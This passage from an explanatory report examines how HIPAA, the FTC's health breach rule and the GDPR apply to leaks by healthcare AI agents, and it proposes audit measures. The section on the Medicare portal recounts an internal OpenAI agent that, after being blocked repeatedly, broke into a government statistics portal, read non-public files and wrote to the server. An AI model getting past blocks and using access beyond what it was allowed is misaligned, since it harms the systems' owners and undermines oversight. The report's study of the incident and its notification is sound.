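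The rule has three exceptions. They cover:

- an employee, or someone else acting under the organisation's authority, who acquires, accesses or uses PHI unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority;
- a person with authorised access who inadvertently discloses PHI to another authorised person at the same organisation;
- a disclosure to an unauthorised person who, the organisation believes in good faith, could not reasonably have kept the information.

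In the first two cases, nobody may go on to use or disclose the information improperly.

The good-faith exception would probably protect a clerk who asked about the missed appointment in order to rebook it and was given information she hadn't asked for. It would not protect a clerk who asked out of curiosity; when HHS issued the rule in 2009, it said the exception would not cover, for example, a receptionist who looks through files to learn about a friend's treatment.

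It is harder to say whether the exception covers the agent. HIPAA's regulations define a person as a human being or an organisation, so software is neither an employee nor a person acting under authority. A hospital could reply that the person is the hospital or its supplier, and that the agent is only a tool. On that reading, good faith would depend on what the operator did. A supplier that tested its update and missed a rare fault would have a much better claim than one that skipped the tests. But an opponent could argue that the exception excuses honest human slips, and that a fault that may repeat across thousands of calls is different. HHS last reviewed its page on the rule in July 2013, and neither the page nor the rule addresses mistakes that software makes on its own.

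This makes no difference to Peter's call, because the good-faith exception covers acquisition, access and use, but not disclosure to an outsider. The exception for inadvertent disclosures doesn't apply either, because Peter has no authorised access to other patients' PHI. The remaining exception depends on the organisation's belief that the recipient couldn't reasonably have retained the information, not on who made the mistake, so it can cover an agent as well as a nurse. HHS's 2009 example was a nurse who hands a patient the wrong discharge papers and takes them back before the patient can read them. The exception would apply if the line had dropped before the agent spoke, but Peter heard the whole sentence.

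The open question of whether the exceptions cover software matters more for mistakes inside the hospital. For example, the agent might load Joan's item during Peter's call but never mention it, or send her summary to the wrong nurse. The safest course is to do the four-factor assessment as if no exception existed. If nobody saw the loaded item, or the nurse deleted the summary at once, the assessment will probably show a low probability of compromise. The hospital then has a defensible record even if a regulator later decides that the exceptions don't cover software.

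HIPAA's exemption for encrypted data doesn't help in any of these cases, because an agent decrypts an item before it speaks.

### The deadline and the letter

A hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. A hospital that has the facts after a week should not wait until the deadline. State law can be stricter. California, for example, gives licensed hospitals and clinics 15 business days.

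HIPAA counts a breach as discovered on the day the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. In its 2009 commentary, HHS added that the 60-day notification period starts when the organisation learns of the incident, even if it is not yet clear that the incident is a breach. If an alert arrives on November 10 and nobody opens it until December 1, the hospital should assume that its deadline is January 9, not January 30.

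A supplier has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital's 60 days may start only then. Joan could wait 120 days for a letter without either missing its 60-day limit. If the supplier is legally the hospital's agent, however, HHS counts the supplier's knowledge as the hospital's, so the two periods run at the same time. The HHS Office for Civil Rights notes that the contract can set a shorter limit. For a health agent, a first warning within 24 hours would be reasonable, with details to follow.

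The letter must describe what happened, including the dates of the breach and its discovery if known, and the types of information involved. It must also explain how the patient can protect herself and what the hospital is doing about the breach, and give a contact. The hospital sends it by first-class post unless she has agreed to email. Because the rule requires only the types of information, Joan's letter can refer to "notes about your health from a phone call" without mentioning alcohol, in case her daughter opens it. A member of staff should also phone Joan, confirm who is on the line, and give her the details.

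The hospital can send several letters as it learns more, so it shouldn't wait until its investigation is finished to send the first. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the news media there. It can report smaller breaches once a year, within 60 days of the year's end, so HHS might not hear about an isolated disclosure in November 2026 until March 1, 2027.

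### Consumer services and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a separate Health Breach Notification Rule for consumer services outside HIPAA. It applies to companies that offer personal health records and to their service providers. A personal health record is an electronic record that has the technical capacity to draw health information from several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps.

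A service that combines hospital records with data from a watch seems to fit that definition. It is less clear whether a general chatbot fits it if users only type in their symptoms. The answer may depend largely on what else the chatbot can connect to.

The FTC's rule defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of identifiable health information, including through a company's own disclosures without the user's permission. The rule has no equivalent of HIPAA's four-factor test. If someone had unauthorised access to the information, the rule presumes that they acquired it unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't.

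The first two enforcement cases, both in 2023, concerned data that companies had allegedly shared themselves, with no hackers involved. The FTC alleged that GoodRx, which offers drug discounts, had shared details of users' medicines and conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies without permission, and had not notified anyone. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Easy Healthcare, which makes the fertility app Premom, agreed to pay $100,000 over similar allegations. Neither case involved an AI agent, but a consumer agent that puts "alcohol" into a web search without the user's permission could raise the same issue.

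In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives organisations much less time to tell the authorities:

| | HIPAA | FTC rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to notify | Covered entities; their business associates notify them | Vendors of personal health records and related companies | Any organisation responsible for the personal data |
| When no notice is due | Low probability of compromise, or an exception | No unauthorised acquisition | To the authority, if a risk to people is unlikely; to individuals, if the risk is not high |
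| Telling the authority | With the patients' letters for 500 or more people, otherwise yearly | With the users' notices for 500 or more people, otherwise yearly | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| Telling the people affected | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Without undue delay |

Organisations can supply the details of a breach in stages, but they have to explain why if they miss the 72-hour deadline. The GDPR also counts accidental loss or alteration of data as a breach, so the false item in Peter's memory might qualify even if nobody had heard Joan's secret. A drawback of the short deadline is that authorities receive many early reports that contain little information. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

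### The Medicare portal

OpenAI investigated an incident in Australia before telling people about it. In June 2026, the company was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and asked it to research medical spending. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote at least one file to the server. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on September 24, the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and the government did not believe that the agent had accessed personal information.

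This was a break-in and not a leak from an agent's memory, so it is useful here only for the notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian time:

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on June 19 until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by August 12 | Up to 54 |
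| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10 | At least 29 |
| Until the agency confirmed the flaw, on September 15 | 5 |
| Until the prime minister told the public, on September 24 | 9 |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

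The most concrete consequence was that the flaw stayed open. Services Australia could still confirm it 88 days after the agent had used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too. For about the last month of that period, OpenAI knew about the incident and the agency did not.

The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

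The government's own investigation, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that uncertainty about whether this incident was something new delayed wider discussion of it. A hospital could easily have the same trouble with Peter's call, which involves neither an attacker nor a snooping employee.

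The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach minor, but its political effects were larger. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The break-in alone might have led to some of this, but Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the public mailbox, and the review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting.

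Twenty-nine days would be well within HIPAA's outer limit of 60 days. A hospital that treats that limit as its target could therefore meet the deadline and still lose its patients' trust. It should give its supplier the phone number of someone who is always on call, and expect the first warning to contain little more than "something went wrong, and these patients may be affected".

### Measures an outsider could check

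Patients, regulators and hospitals choosing a supplier can't inspect every log entry. They could ask for a few numbers every quarter, but an operator can improve each of these without improving the programme, so each needs a companion:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead | What to ask for with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Days from each leak to the first alert | It omits leaks that nobody found | The longest case, and results from planted leaks |
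| Accesses explained | Accesses with a reason that the hospital's own data confirm, divided by all accesses | Broad explanations clear snoopers too | The share of known improper accesses that the same explanations would have cleared |
| Overrides reviewed | Overrides checked against arrivals and staff rotas within a week, divided by all overrides | A reviewer can approve everything unread | The share of planted improper overrides that reviewers caught |
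| Deletion tests passed | Planted facts that no search or question can recover after deletion, divided by all planted facts | The test may skip the backups or a supplier's copies | The list of copies that the test covered |

Time to detection is the easiest measure to misread. A hospital that finds nine leaks within a day and a tenth after five years can report a median of one day, although the average is about six months. The figure may also rise when the programme improves, because a hospital that starts reading its old logs will find old snooping. An outsider should ask how many cases the hospital found itself and how many came from complaints. The report should give the time from detection to notice separately, since the two delays had different causes in the Medicare case.

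The 94% of accesses explained at the University of Michigan is a rough reference point for a record system. An agent should be able to explain a larger share, because its log contains the question that prompted each access.

The targets for overrides and deletion tests are both 100%, but a perfect score on a small number of deletion tests is weak evidence. If an operator passes 20 out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 passes in a row, the upper limit is 3%. Software can run these tests overnight on invented patients, so it is reasonable to expect an operator to run more than 20.

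Someone other than the operator should choose the planted cases, and the operator's staff shouldn't know when they are coming. The organisation that already holds the log's hashes could choose them, since it doesn't benefit from a good result.
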